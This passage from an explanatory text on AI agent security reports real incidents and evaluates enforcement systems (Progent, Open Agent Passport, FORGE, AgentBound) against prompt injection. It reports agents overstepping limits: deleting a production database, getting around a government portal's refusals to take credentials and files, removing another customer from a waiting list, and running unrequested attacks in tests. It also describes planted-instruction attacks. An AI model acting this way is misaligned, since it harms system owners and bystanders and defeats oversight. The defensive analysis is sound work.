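Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, which is text that the model reads along with everything else in its context. It makes some tool calls less likely. A permission works at the decision point, after the model has written the call. The freeze could have taken this form:

`deny write, delete on production_database while freeze = on`

With an enforcement point in front of the database, this rule blocks the deletion whatever the model has read, forgotten or misunderstood.

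Even a very obedient agent will eventually break an instruction if it works for long enough. Suppose that it disregards the instruction with probability p at each action, and that the actions are independent. Over n actions, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the probability of at least one error is about 63%. This figure is only an illustration because real errors are not independent, but a company that runs thousands of agents should expect some violations even if each agent is reliable. A rule can also contain mistakes, but it always produces the same result for the same request.

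Some requirements, such as writing politely or preferring the simpler of two repairs, have to remain instructions because access rules can't enforce them. Sometimes the customer also wants the agent to change the live database, and a permanent ban would make it useless for that job. The customer can then lift the freeze for one operation, or the decision point can require approval. The agent should not be able to lift the freeze itself, especially since experiments have found agents choosing more powerful tools than their task needs.

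An instruction also covers only what its writer thought of. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's agency for signals intelligence and cyber security, describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to carry out its user's request. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. Few users would think to forbid it in advance. A booking system that let customers change only their own place would have blocked the removal, whether it came from a person or an agent. The customer who lost the place had no say in the user's instructions and could rely only on the booking system for protection.

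### A research question about skin medicines

Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's universal health insurance, was in the same position. It ran the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website where researchers look up totals for medical spending. Australian officials said the portal was separate from the systems that handle individual claims and personal information (News, *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites*, 2026).

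OpenAI was running an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full set of safeguards in its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. OpenAI gives its models research questions like those users might ask, to improve how they find and interpret public information. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics but had difficulty finding the figures. It discovered a way to gain non-public access to the portal and searched technical information and source code for the answer. It ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical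 records.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that the company's models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". It doesn't make clear whether anyone had told the model to keep to published sources or whether OpenAI had simply expected it to. Neither would have limited what the model could access. The model had a live internet connection, and OpenAI had placed no effective check between that connection and the portal.

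Most of the dates come from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the access took place between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of earlier training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. Staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September with help from penetration testers (specialists who try to break into systems with the owner's consent). They took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the access and at least 34 days after OpenAI learned of it.

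Accounts of what the agent took have changed. OpenAI's email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September and rated the incident as low impact. Ten days later, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Credentials are more sensitive than a table of statistics because they may give access to other resources, and the statement, as quoted by IT-Online, does not specify what these credentials gave access to. The first assessment relied heavily on the account of the company whose agent had caused the incident, although Services Australia was also reviewing its own logs to see whether the activity went further than the email described.

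OpenAI's review also found agent activity at three other bodies. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, at first described these interactions as entirely normal, with access only to public information. OpenAI later gave a less reassuring account. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve configuration details and survey totals. OpenAI says it is unclear how far that information should have been accessible, because that depends on the access policies of the agency that runs the system. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a public mapping tool returned operational logs along with its statistics. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents downloaded what appears to have been public material and tried but failed to get past the access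 controls.

### What the portal checked

The portal refused some requests. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said that blocks had been "telling the AI agent, 'no'" and that the agent found a way around them. In an email to Services Australia, OpenAI identified the weakness as being in the public reporting interface, which anyone could get past without an account or password. In reference monitor terms, the portal had a check that a requester could bypass. It failed to restrict visitors without an account to reading the published tables.

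The government had given the portal modest protection because it considered the contents harmless. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI sau vụ thâm nhập dữ liệu* reports that Marles compared the barrier to a fence that was not very high, and said the government had since published the information the agent reached. Modest protection is defensible for the statistics alone, but the server also held source code, internal files and credentials. An asset-first analysis would have listed these separately and recorded that an anonymous visitor could read some of them and write files. It would not have needed to predict the behaviour of AI agents, because anyone on the internet could have used the same weakness.

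Government systems also failed to detect the breach. Albanese promised that the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed before a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the breach "might not have been discovered" without his company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also called the breach "not super-sophisticated". Kwon is an interested party, but neither remark flatters OpenAI. The company had taken about four weeks to send the email. Kwon said it had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it now thought it better to notify those affected even with partial information.

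The public accounts don't state which requests the portal's defences blocked or by what rule, how long the weakness had existed, whether anyone else had used it, or whether the agent's activity set off an alarm that staff overlooked. The government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations in November, but it has not released the full report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Albanese suggested national security was the reason. Marles said the report showed that the government had "really good cybersecurity protections in place", but outsiders cannot yet check that claim against what happened to the portal.

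Government services minister Katy Gallagher asked for the portal's data to move to data.gov.au, the government's better-protected site for open data. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the Department of Home Affairs has ordered a stocktake of systems across the government by March 2027, to find configuration weaknesses that AI agents could exploit. A stocktake suits this problem because inventories tend to leave out old portals that nobody considers sensitive.

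### Who could have put a check there

| | Replit | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The live database of executives and companies | Internal files, credentials and unpublished statistics |
| Whose it was | The agent's own user's | Services Australia's, which had no part in the agent's work |
| Missing or inadequate check | Nothing stopped a development agent from deleting production data, and no rule enforced the freeze | Visitors could get around the portal's refusals, and nobody noticed when one did |
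| Who could install it | Replit | Services Australia at the portal, OpenAI on its agent's connection to the internet |

Lemkin had chosen Replit, could have kept the valuable records somewhere else, and had a supplier to complain to when things went wrong. Services Australia had not chosen OpenAI's agent and did not know that it existed. It could not set the agent's permissions, read its instructions or ask for safeguards, so it controlled only its own check on access.

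OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives the models stored copies of web pages instead. It also says that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. These measures would have protected all four Australian bodies, including those with weak checks of their own. But Services Australia cannot verify them, and they apply only to OpenAI's agents. The isolation around a test can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026).

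According to Information Age's timeline, the same agent tried to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare just before it turned to the Medicare portal. The institute's controls stopped it and the portal's did not, although the agent had not changed in between. This compares only two websites, and the institute may have had stronger software or just a different kind of weakness that the agent missed. Still, the owner of a resource can evidently stop an agent that its developer has failed to restrain.

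At the hearing, Kwon similarly urged Australian organisations to invest more in website safeguards, since other people might use agents to break in on purpose. The advice is sound, though his company has an interest in sharing the responsibility. Besides the stocktake of its own systems, the government plans to require developers of the most advanced models to maintain security controls throughout development and report incidents rapidly.

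### How often agents overstep in tests

Two incidents can't show how common such behaviour is, but two sets of figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, give some idea.

In one set of tests the agents had access to the live internet, so their actions could affect real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). AAP, the Australian news agency, attributes 17 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The institute did not name the model responsible for one case, which involved fake identities. Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the non-profit CivAI, thought that the model was Anthropic's and that the agent had apparently been aware it was targeting a real person. Anthropic said it was working with the institute to get more details and was conducting its own investigation.

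The other result comes from a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber classifiers switched off. These classifiers are separate programs that screen a model's work for signs of hacking. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs.

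Neither percentage is a rate for ordinary use. The simulation tested a model without a working classifier, one of the finished product's defences, which might have stopped some of the attacks. The two results also count different things, since an unsanctioned action on the internet can fall far short of a completed attack. The difference between the two OpenAI models has more than one possible explanation. Astra may attempt such attacks more often, or it may attempt them about as often but succeed more of the time because it is more capable. The distinction makes little practical difference to the owner of a system the model can reach, because a newer model may be able to exploit a weakness that was too difficult for an earlier one.

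## Progent and Open Agent Passport: checking each tool call before it runs

A rule enforced on every call to the live database would have stopped Replit's agent from deleting it. Progent, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, and two other universities, checks each call to any of an agent's tools against rules before it runs. Shi, He and colleagues (*Progent*, 2025) chose to check tool calls because an ordinary program can compare a tool's name and arguments with a rule without using a model.

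### How Progent decides

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names one tool, either allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. Each condition applies to a single argument and can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, match text against a pattern, or combine such tests with "and", "or" and "not". A rule applies only if all its conditions hold.

When the agent calls a tool, Progent collects the rules for that tool and checks the ones that forbid calls before the ones that allow them. Progent follows the first rule that applies. If none applies, it blocks the call, so the agent can't use a tool that has no rules.

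Each rule can also specify what happens after a refusal. Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or send the agent an error message. Shi and colleagues used the error message in their experiments. It contains the reason for the refusal, the user's task and an instruction to try something else, so that the agent can continue the legitimate work after Progent blocks an attack.

Suppose the online shop lets an agent pay its suppliers. A small policy in Progent's style might be:

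```
forbid send_money when { amount > 500 }
allow  send_money when { recipient in ["Kessler Couriers", "Northside Paper"] }
```

| Call | Circumstances | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `send_money("Kessler Couriers", 480)` | Monday's delivery bill | Allow |
| `send_money("E. Vance", 180)` | An email contained a planted instruction to pay this person | Block, because no rule allows this recipient |
| `send_money("Kessler Couriers", 480)` | On Tuesday the agent finds a copy of Monday's bill and pays it again | Allow |

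The duplicate payment costs the shop €480. Progent allows it because the call is identical to Monday's, and its conditions can't include a check of the shop's accounts. The limit applies to each payment separately, so ten payments of €480 would also pass. Lowering it would reduce the loss from each mistake but block payment of more genuine bills.

Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not cover attacks that use only the permissions a task needs. In their example, an attacker gets an agent to choose his product from several valid options.

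### Why widening a policy needs approval

People can write Progent's rules by hand and keep them fixed across tasks, as the shop would probably do with its €500 limit. A fixed rule takes priority over rules written for one task. This applies to permissions as well as prohibitions, so a task's own policy can't correct a fixed rule that allows too much.

For the rest, Progent has a language model write a policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside content. The request may not include everything the task requires. In the paper's example, a user tells the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent learns only after opening the email that it must read recent mail and post a summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the policy has to expand to allow those actions. But one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction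 to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the agent receives it the same way it received Alice's list, by reading an email.

Progent deals with this in steps. After a tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need changing, without seeing what the tool returned. If so, it writes a new policy with the result in view. An ordinary program then compares the two versions. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

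A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change needs approval. Progent tests the condition with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse. If an update raised the shop's limit to €600, a payment of €550 to Kessler would be such a case. An update that removed five tools and added one would also need approval, because of the added tool. An update that only restricted Slack messages to the user's own account would not need approval.

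Narrowing the policy by mistake makes some extra work for the user, but widening it by mistake may allow the call an attacker needs. Under this arrangement, the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. This property holds even if planted text has taken control of the model that writes the policy. It doesn't help if the first policy was too wide, which can happen when a model misjudges an innocent request.

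Progent also depends on whoever approves its policy updates. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results may lead these updates to relax the rules. The solver detects the relaxation, but the approver still has to refuse it. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that avoids this problem by generating the policy once per task, before the agent begins, when less is known about what the task will involve.

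### Progent on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence for Progent comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for prompt injection. It simulates an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same simulated setting gives 629 attack cases. In each case, the researchers plant the attacker's instruction in material that the agent will read during the task.

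Ordinary programs check the result to see whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Shi and colleagues also used ASB (Agent Security Bench), which has ten scenarios and five templates for the attack.

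| Benchmark | Agent's model | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Shi and colleagues report that GPT-4o maintained its task completion rate on AgentDojo, with or without attacks, and had a comparable rate on ASB. They found that other agent models' completion rates on AgentDojo fell only marginally, if at all, without attacks and improved under attack. Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta-SecAlign-70B already resisted most of the attacks, but the policy still stopped about nine in ten of those that would have succeeded.

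These figures come from a configuration that approved every widening automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee about shrinking permissions did not apply. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which reduced the attack rate for GPT-4o to 2.5% when left unchanged for the whole task. Allowing updates improved both security and task completion. Refusing every widening gave the lowest attack rate of the automatic settings. A company that wants the guarantee can't assume it will also get the task completion reported with automatic approval, unless a person reviews the requests. Reviewing them may be manageable, since only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were widenings.

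With manual approval, the attack success rate fell to zero. But the researchers assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would never allow payments to just anyone and would reject a malicious address. Real reviewers get tired and don't always recognise such addresses.

Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Their reason is fair, since an attacker who controls the hotel information could falsify it and fool a person too. But the 1.0% therefore excludes a type of harm that rules on tool calls can't prevent. On ASB, most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules based on human knowledge of which tools to trust reduced the attack success rate to zero.

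Debenedetti and colleagues had warned that a defence against any particular attack is easy to build, so a proper test needs attackers who adapt. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks, including planted text that told the policy-writing model to permit the attacker's tools. They report only a marginal increase in successful attacks, even when every widening of the policy was approved. But they were testing their own defence, and outsiders with more time might find more successful attacks.

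### Open Agent Passport and its $5,000 prize

Open Agent Passport also checks each tool call before it runs, but its permissions belong to the agent and stay the same from task to task. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents it as an open specification. Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops and operates the implementation he tested.

The passport is a digitally signed record of who the agent is, what it may do and within what limits, such as a maximum payment. A separate file, the policy pack, lists the conditions for refusing each type of action. Before a tool runs, the software around the agent pauses the call and requests a decision. The decision point refuses the call if the passport is inactive, if it doesn't list the action, if no policy pack covers the action, or if the agent's owner has not proved their identity to the required level. It then checks the pack's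 conditions and refuses if any is met. Otherwise it allows the call. Every decision goes into a signed log. The specification also includes a third possible decision, to ask a person, but the tested software did not yet support it.

APort used the system to check an AI banking agent's tool calls and invited the public to talk the agent into unauthorised transfers. By March 2026, the trial had produced 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions. It had five levels and offered $5,000 to anyone who beat the hardest. Uchibeke compares the easiest level, where the policy allowed almost any payment, with the hardest.

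| | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions | 586 | 1,911 |
| Successful attacks | 588 | 0 |
| Success rate | 74.6% | 0% |

Seven of the 588 successes date from before the policy check was fully in place. Under the permissive policy, the model was nearly the only defence. It declined to request a transfer in 202 attempts, about a quarter, and the policy blocked five more. The model is therefore a poor defence against people trying to deceive it.

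The zero needs more care. If every attempt had the same probability p of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing no success in 879 would be (1 − p)⁸⁷⁹. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/879) ≈ 0.0034,

so the result would rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 0.34%. Independence is doubtful. The two levels alone account for 1,667 attempts, more than the number of sessions in the whole trial, so some sessions must have included several attempts. One person's attempts tend to use the same ideas. If the 879 had come from 100 people, for example, and each person's attempts had always succeeded or failed together, the bound would be about 3%. A percentage also suits this kind of check badly. Since the policy gives the same answer to the same request, a gap that one attacker discovers would work every time.

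Both groups faced the same model and interface, and the median attempt lasted two turns at both levels. But participants chose their own level, and Uchibeke says the hardest level attracted more persistent people. Their persistence should have made the policy more likely to fail, so it doesn't explain the zero success rate. He also points out that participants mostly tried persuasion and seldom attacked the software. They couldn't read the policy, so they couldn't search it for gaps.

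A bigger problem for the comparison is that the paper describes the restrictive policy in two conflicting ways. In one place the policy has no capabilities and a limit of $0, and in another it allows transfers to listed recipients within set amounts. If the passport listed no capabilities, the decision point had to refuse every transfer, whatever anyone said to the model. The trial would then show that nobody got around the check, which is useful to know, but not whether the check can tell a good payment from a bad one. Uchibeke didn't measure legitimate work at either level.

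The check took a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests to APort's cloud service, excluding network time between the customer's computer and the service. Running the check locally took 174 milliseconds because the software starts a separate Python process. Uchibeke notes that tools typically take from 200 milliseconds to several seconds to run, so either delay would be tolerable for most agents.

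### Refusing tool calls by default

Both systems refuse a call unless something permits it, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Open Agent Passport also refuses if the decision service can't be reached, though an operator can switch this off during development.

In September 2026, specialists from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute recommended the same default to companies that run or are building agents, and called it the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They advised companies to have a policy engine evaluate every tool call, and to send high-impact actions to a person however confident the model is. For the engine, they suggested Cedar or Open Policy Agent, two existing policy languages with software to evaluate them. Four of the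 five authors work for AWS, and Amazon created Cedar, but companies can follow the advice without using it.

The default protects a company from tools and arguments it forgot to consider, but not from permissions that are too broad. If a rule allows an agent to run any command on a server, the default will block few dangerous calls.

### When each call is harmless by itself

The AWS and SANS specialists also warn against giving one agent all three of access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders, though each may be reasonable alone. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which an agent is allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, but sending email after reading the file can leak it.

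A policy on single calls can't express this. It defines a set of allowed calls, which the agent may make in any order and any number of times. To prevent the leak, the company would have to forbid either reading the file or sending email, and would lose the harmless uses of whichever it forbade. Progent can react to earlier events only if the model that updates its policy detects the danger and removes a permission in time. Uchibeke acknowledges the same weakness, giving the example of someone who splits a large transfer into small ones that each stay under the limit. He says a draft of the next version keeps running totals.

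Context can also make an alarming call acceptable. Errico's example is an agent that deletes database records after the user asked it to clean up test data.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, check each call against a record of what came before. Their system, FORGE, logs messages, tool calls and tool results as events and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. The policy is written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. In simplified notation, a policy against leaks looks like this:

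```
tainted(e)  if  from_outside(e)
tainted(e)  if  depends_on(e, d) and tainted(d)
secret(e)   if  confidential(e)
secret(e)   if  depends_on(e, d) and secret(d)
deny(a)     if  sends_outside(a) and tainted(a) and secret(a)
```

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a supplier's document, and the document contains a planted instruction to email internal data to a stranger. FORGE labels the document as coming from outside. The agent follows the instruction and opens an internal file, which FORGE labels as confidential. When the agent then tries to send the email, FORGE traces the call back through the links, finds both labels and blocks it. If the agent had never opened the confidential file, it could still email a summary of the document. The company therefore doesn't have to keep the three abilities in separate agents, because the check applies only when a call combines all three.

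The rules apply at every step, so a label survives even if the agent summarises the file, passes the summary to a second agent and has that agent send the email. The links also keep unrelated work separate, so if two agents run at the same time and never exchange anything, a secret that one has read doesn't affect the other.

A policy can block an action because an earlier event happened or because a required one did not. Palumbo and colleagues wrote a rule that blocks a coding assistant from publishing code until security scans have covered every recent edit. In a system that looks up drug safety information, each agent needed a supervisor's approval before querying a government database. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With enforcement, they made none and still reached the correct answer in every trial, but took somewhat longer because they had to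 ask for approval and retry.

### What checking the history costs

FORGE can't detect which parts of a model's context the model used, so it treats everything the model writes as dependent on every message it was given. Once an agent has read both a planted document and a confidential file, any email it writes gets both labels, even if the email draws on neither. Palumbo and colleagues accept these false links because missing a real one could allow a leak.

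Their AgentDojo results show how much useful work a policy can prevent. They ran GPT-4o five times on each of 97 tasks without attacks and 949 cases with attacks. One of their two history policies, taken from an earlier system called FIDES, blocks any consequential call once untrusted content has entered the agent's context. The other, their own, checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. They also tested a simpler defence, in which a model picks the tools for a task in advance.

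| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 56.9% | 25.2% |
| Tools picked in advance | 72.4% | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 32.2% | 31.0% | 1.5% |
| FORGE with its own policy | 57.3% | 49.4% | 1.7% |

Some attacks counted as successful had only been attempted. Without those, the two history policies let through 1.0% and 0.8% of attacks. The remaining successes were in the agent's written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test. AgentDojo has a built-in defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. Adding it raised task completion under FORGE's own policy to 62.5% without attacks and 63.8% with them.

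The history policies were safer than picking tools in advance, but they took much more work. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on the harm an attack could do, so it is probably easier to justify for a bank than for someone who uses an agent to sort newsletters. We can't use these figures to rank FORGE against Progent, because Palumbo and colleagues didn't run Progent. Attacks on undefended GPT-4o also succeeded 39.9% of the time in Shi's tests and 25.2% in Palumbo's, so the set-ups must have differed.

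A policy that fits the work closely can improve results. On a benchmark of airline customer service, average task success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% when FORGE enforced the airline's rules on matters such as cancellations, though one of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly worse. In a retail version, average success rose from 86.3% to 87.4%. The gains came from tasks in which FORGE had blocked an action. The agent learned from the refusal what was wrong and could correct itself before breaking a rule.

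The decision adds little delay, with a median of 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side when 32 agents were running at once. The extra work after a refusal takes more time. Alternatively, a second model can read the whole conversation before each important call. *NOMOS* (2026) rebuilt a system of that kind and found that it made simulated customer-service sessions 74% longer on average. The paper's own system uses fixed rules and takes microseconds.

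### What the record has to contain

FORGE guarantees that a call the policy forbids will not run, as long as FORGE intercepts every relevant action and the record describes events accurately. An agent that opens a network connection in a way FORGE doesn't monitor breaks both conditions, because the data leaves unchecked and later decisions rely on an incomplete history. Zhou and Zhang attach the same condition to history-based checks in general. Some effects also never appear in a call's arguments.

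The agent's own statements shouldn't count as evidence of what has happened. An agent may wrongly report that a customer agreed to a refund, either because it misread the conversation or because planted text told it to. NOMOS therefore takes facts only from actual tool results and from what the user wrote. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that checks whether a call's arguments come from trusted material, whether the session has met the call's requirements, and whether the call would complete a forbidden combination.

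The shop could use a history rule to catch its duplicate payment, provided that the payment tool requires an invoice number:

`deny(a) if pays(a, invoice) and already_paid(invoice)`

If the agent had made both payments in one session, the record of that session would be enough to show that the invoice had already been paid. In the example, it paid the bill on Monday and the copy on Tuesday, probably in separate sessions, so that information would have to come from the shop's accounting system. The rule also works only if the copy has the same number as the original. A false invoice with a new number, from a supplier on the approved list, would still go through.

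## AgentBound and where to place the enforcement point

A check on a tool call covers what the agent requests, but the program behind the tool may do something else. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious "Google Maps" server. Its function for looking up a place takes one argument, the place's identifier, but sends the request to another address instead of Google's. The agent's call looks the same as a call to a legitimate server, so Progent's rules would allow it.

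Many MCP servers run on the same computer as the agent and inherit all its permissions. A server that only needs to look up places can therefore read the user's private keys. AgentBound puts each server in its own container, an isolated environment with restricted access to the computer's files and network. A manifest lists what the server may use.

### A manifest for a maps server

The manifest is a short file meant to come with the server. It describes the server's purpose in English, for human reviewers, and lists the capabilities the server needs. To draw up the list of possible capabilities, Bühler and colleagues collected 16 uses of agents from the literature, matched them with Android's app permissions, and dropped the ones that apply only to phones. In simplified notation, a manifest for the maps server could be:

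```
description: looks up places with Google Maps
capabilities:
  mcp.ac.network.client     connect to other computers
  mcp.ac.system.env.read    read settings, such as an access key
```

These capabilities are general, so the user makes them specific when the server starts. Here the user would approve only the host `maps.googleapis.com` and the setting that holds the key. If the agent requests a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound stops the run.

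Inside the container, the server can access only the folders and settings that the user approved. A firewall blocks connections to all but the approved hosts, so the malicious server can't connect to its other address. It can't read the user's private keys either, because they aren't in the container. The server's code needs no changes.

### How accurate the generated manifests are

Thousands of MCP servers already exist without manifests, so Bühler and colleagues built an agent to write them. GPT-5 mini drafts five manifests from a server's code and documentation, and GPT-5 merges them into one. According to the manifests generated for 296 of the most popular servers, 83.1% of the servers need outgoing network access and 74.1% need to read files. At least 57% therefore need both, which is enough to leak a file unless the user approves only specific folders and hosts.

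The paper's main accuracy figure, 80.9%, comes from a review in which the researchers sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers. About three quarters never replied. The published percentages work out to 17 developers who accepted the manifest, four who rejected it and four who were still discussing it. The 80.9% is the 17 acceptances out of the 21 developers who had decided. That is a small sample, and developers who answer such requests may not be typical.

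Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 entries (96.4%), but much of that agreement is easy to reach because few servers use a camera or microphone and both versions leave these out. The whole manifest matched for 28 of the 48 servers. Most differences were omissions, which would stop a server from doing part of its job until somebody corrected the manifest. An unnecessary capability is harder to notice because the server keeps working. The researchers judged the manifests by reading them and did not run all 296 servers under them to see what broke.

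### What the container blocked and missed

The security test used 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped the attacks in eight, missed those in five, and stopped only some of the attacks in the last one, which combined several.

| Attack | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maps and weather servers switch to another host | Blocked | The firewall allows only the approved host |
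| A tool's description tells the model to read a confidential file | Blocked | The file is not in the container |
| A time server's description tells the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers | Missed | The transfer goes through a different tool, which has permission to make it |
| An attacker slips commands into a server's database queries | Missed | The server needs its database to work |

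Bühler and colleagues conclude that AgentBound prevents every attack that targets system resources and goes outside the policy. This is almost true by definition, so the types of attack it missed are more informative. A check on arguments could have stopped the redirected transfer by comparing the recipient with an approved list, but it would have missed the maps attack. The researchers wrote ten of the manifests by hand during the test, and one researcher approved the specific permissions, whereas a hurried user might approve more.

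The container added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's start-up. After that, common operations such as reading a file took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux.

### Six places for the check

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and compares six positions for the enforcement point, including AgentBound's container. It describes a trade-off in which moving the check away from the model and closer to the resource strengthens enforcement but leaves the check with less information about the task and the reason for the request. The table builds on this comparison by adding ways a request could bypass each check.

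| Position | What it sees | What it can block | How a request might never reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool's name and arguments | Tools and arguments outside the rules | A sub-agent or script calls the tool directly |
| In the orchestrating program | The task, earlier steps and sub-agents | Actions that don't fit the task or its history | Part of the work runs in another program |
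| In the tool wrapper | One tool's arguments | Unsuitable values, such as an outside recipient | Another tool can do the same thing |
| At the gateway or tool server | The credential, operation and requested object | Requests the credential doesn't cover | The agent has its own connection to the service |
| In the sandbox | Files, processes and network connections | Access to anything outside the sandbox | The action takes place on another machine, or after the session |
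| At the service that owns the resource | The account, operation and actual resource | Whatever the account may not do | A copy of the data exists somewhere else |

Suppose a clerk at the online shop asks the agent to delete March's shipping labels, and the agent calls `delete_file("labels/march/0417.pdf")`. A colleague reorganising the folders on the shop's file server has accidentally turned `labels/march` into a link to `invoices/march`. The computer follows such links automatically, so the call would delete an invoice that the shop has to keep.

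A guard beside the model allows the deletion because its rules permit deletions inside `labels`. The orchestrating program has even less reason to block it, because it can also confirm that the clerk asked for this and that no outside document suggested it. The tool wrapper confirms that the path has the right form, and the gateway confirms that the agent's credential covers deleting labels. All four allow the wrong deletion even though they apply their rules correctly to the path they receive.

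If the sandbox contains only `labels`, the link's target is missing and the deletion fails. If it contains the whole drive and the tool has write access, the deletion succeeds. AgentBound lists writing and deleting as separate capabilities, but Bühler and colleagues note that an implementation may treat them as one. Their implementation uses Docker, where a folder is normally either read-only or writable, so a tool allowed to save labels could usually delete them too.

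The file server finally receives a request to delete an invoice. It can refuse if the agent's account has no permission to delete invoices, or if a rule protects invoices for several years. The request doesn't show that the clerk meant a label, so if the account is allowed to delete anything on the drive, the invoice is lost.

The comparison comes out differently without the faulty link. If planted text in an email had caused the agent to delete a genuine label, the file server would receive an ordinary, permitted deletion request, and only the orchestrating program would have the history needed to recognise the problem. Surapani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by tracing an email that an injected instruction causes an agent to write. A guard in the orchestrating program can connect the email with the text that prompted it, but only a check at the mail service can refuse a message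 that bypassed the orchestrating program. They therefore recommend several layers, based on the information available at each position, but they did not measure how much each layer adds.

### Deciding on the file instead of its name

The first four checks failed on the invoice because they decided on a name, and the name led to a different object. Let r(n, t) be the object that name n refers to at time t. If a check looks at the name at time t₁ and the computer uses it at time t₂, the decision holds for the object only if

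r(n, t₁) = r(n, t₂).

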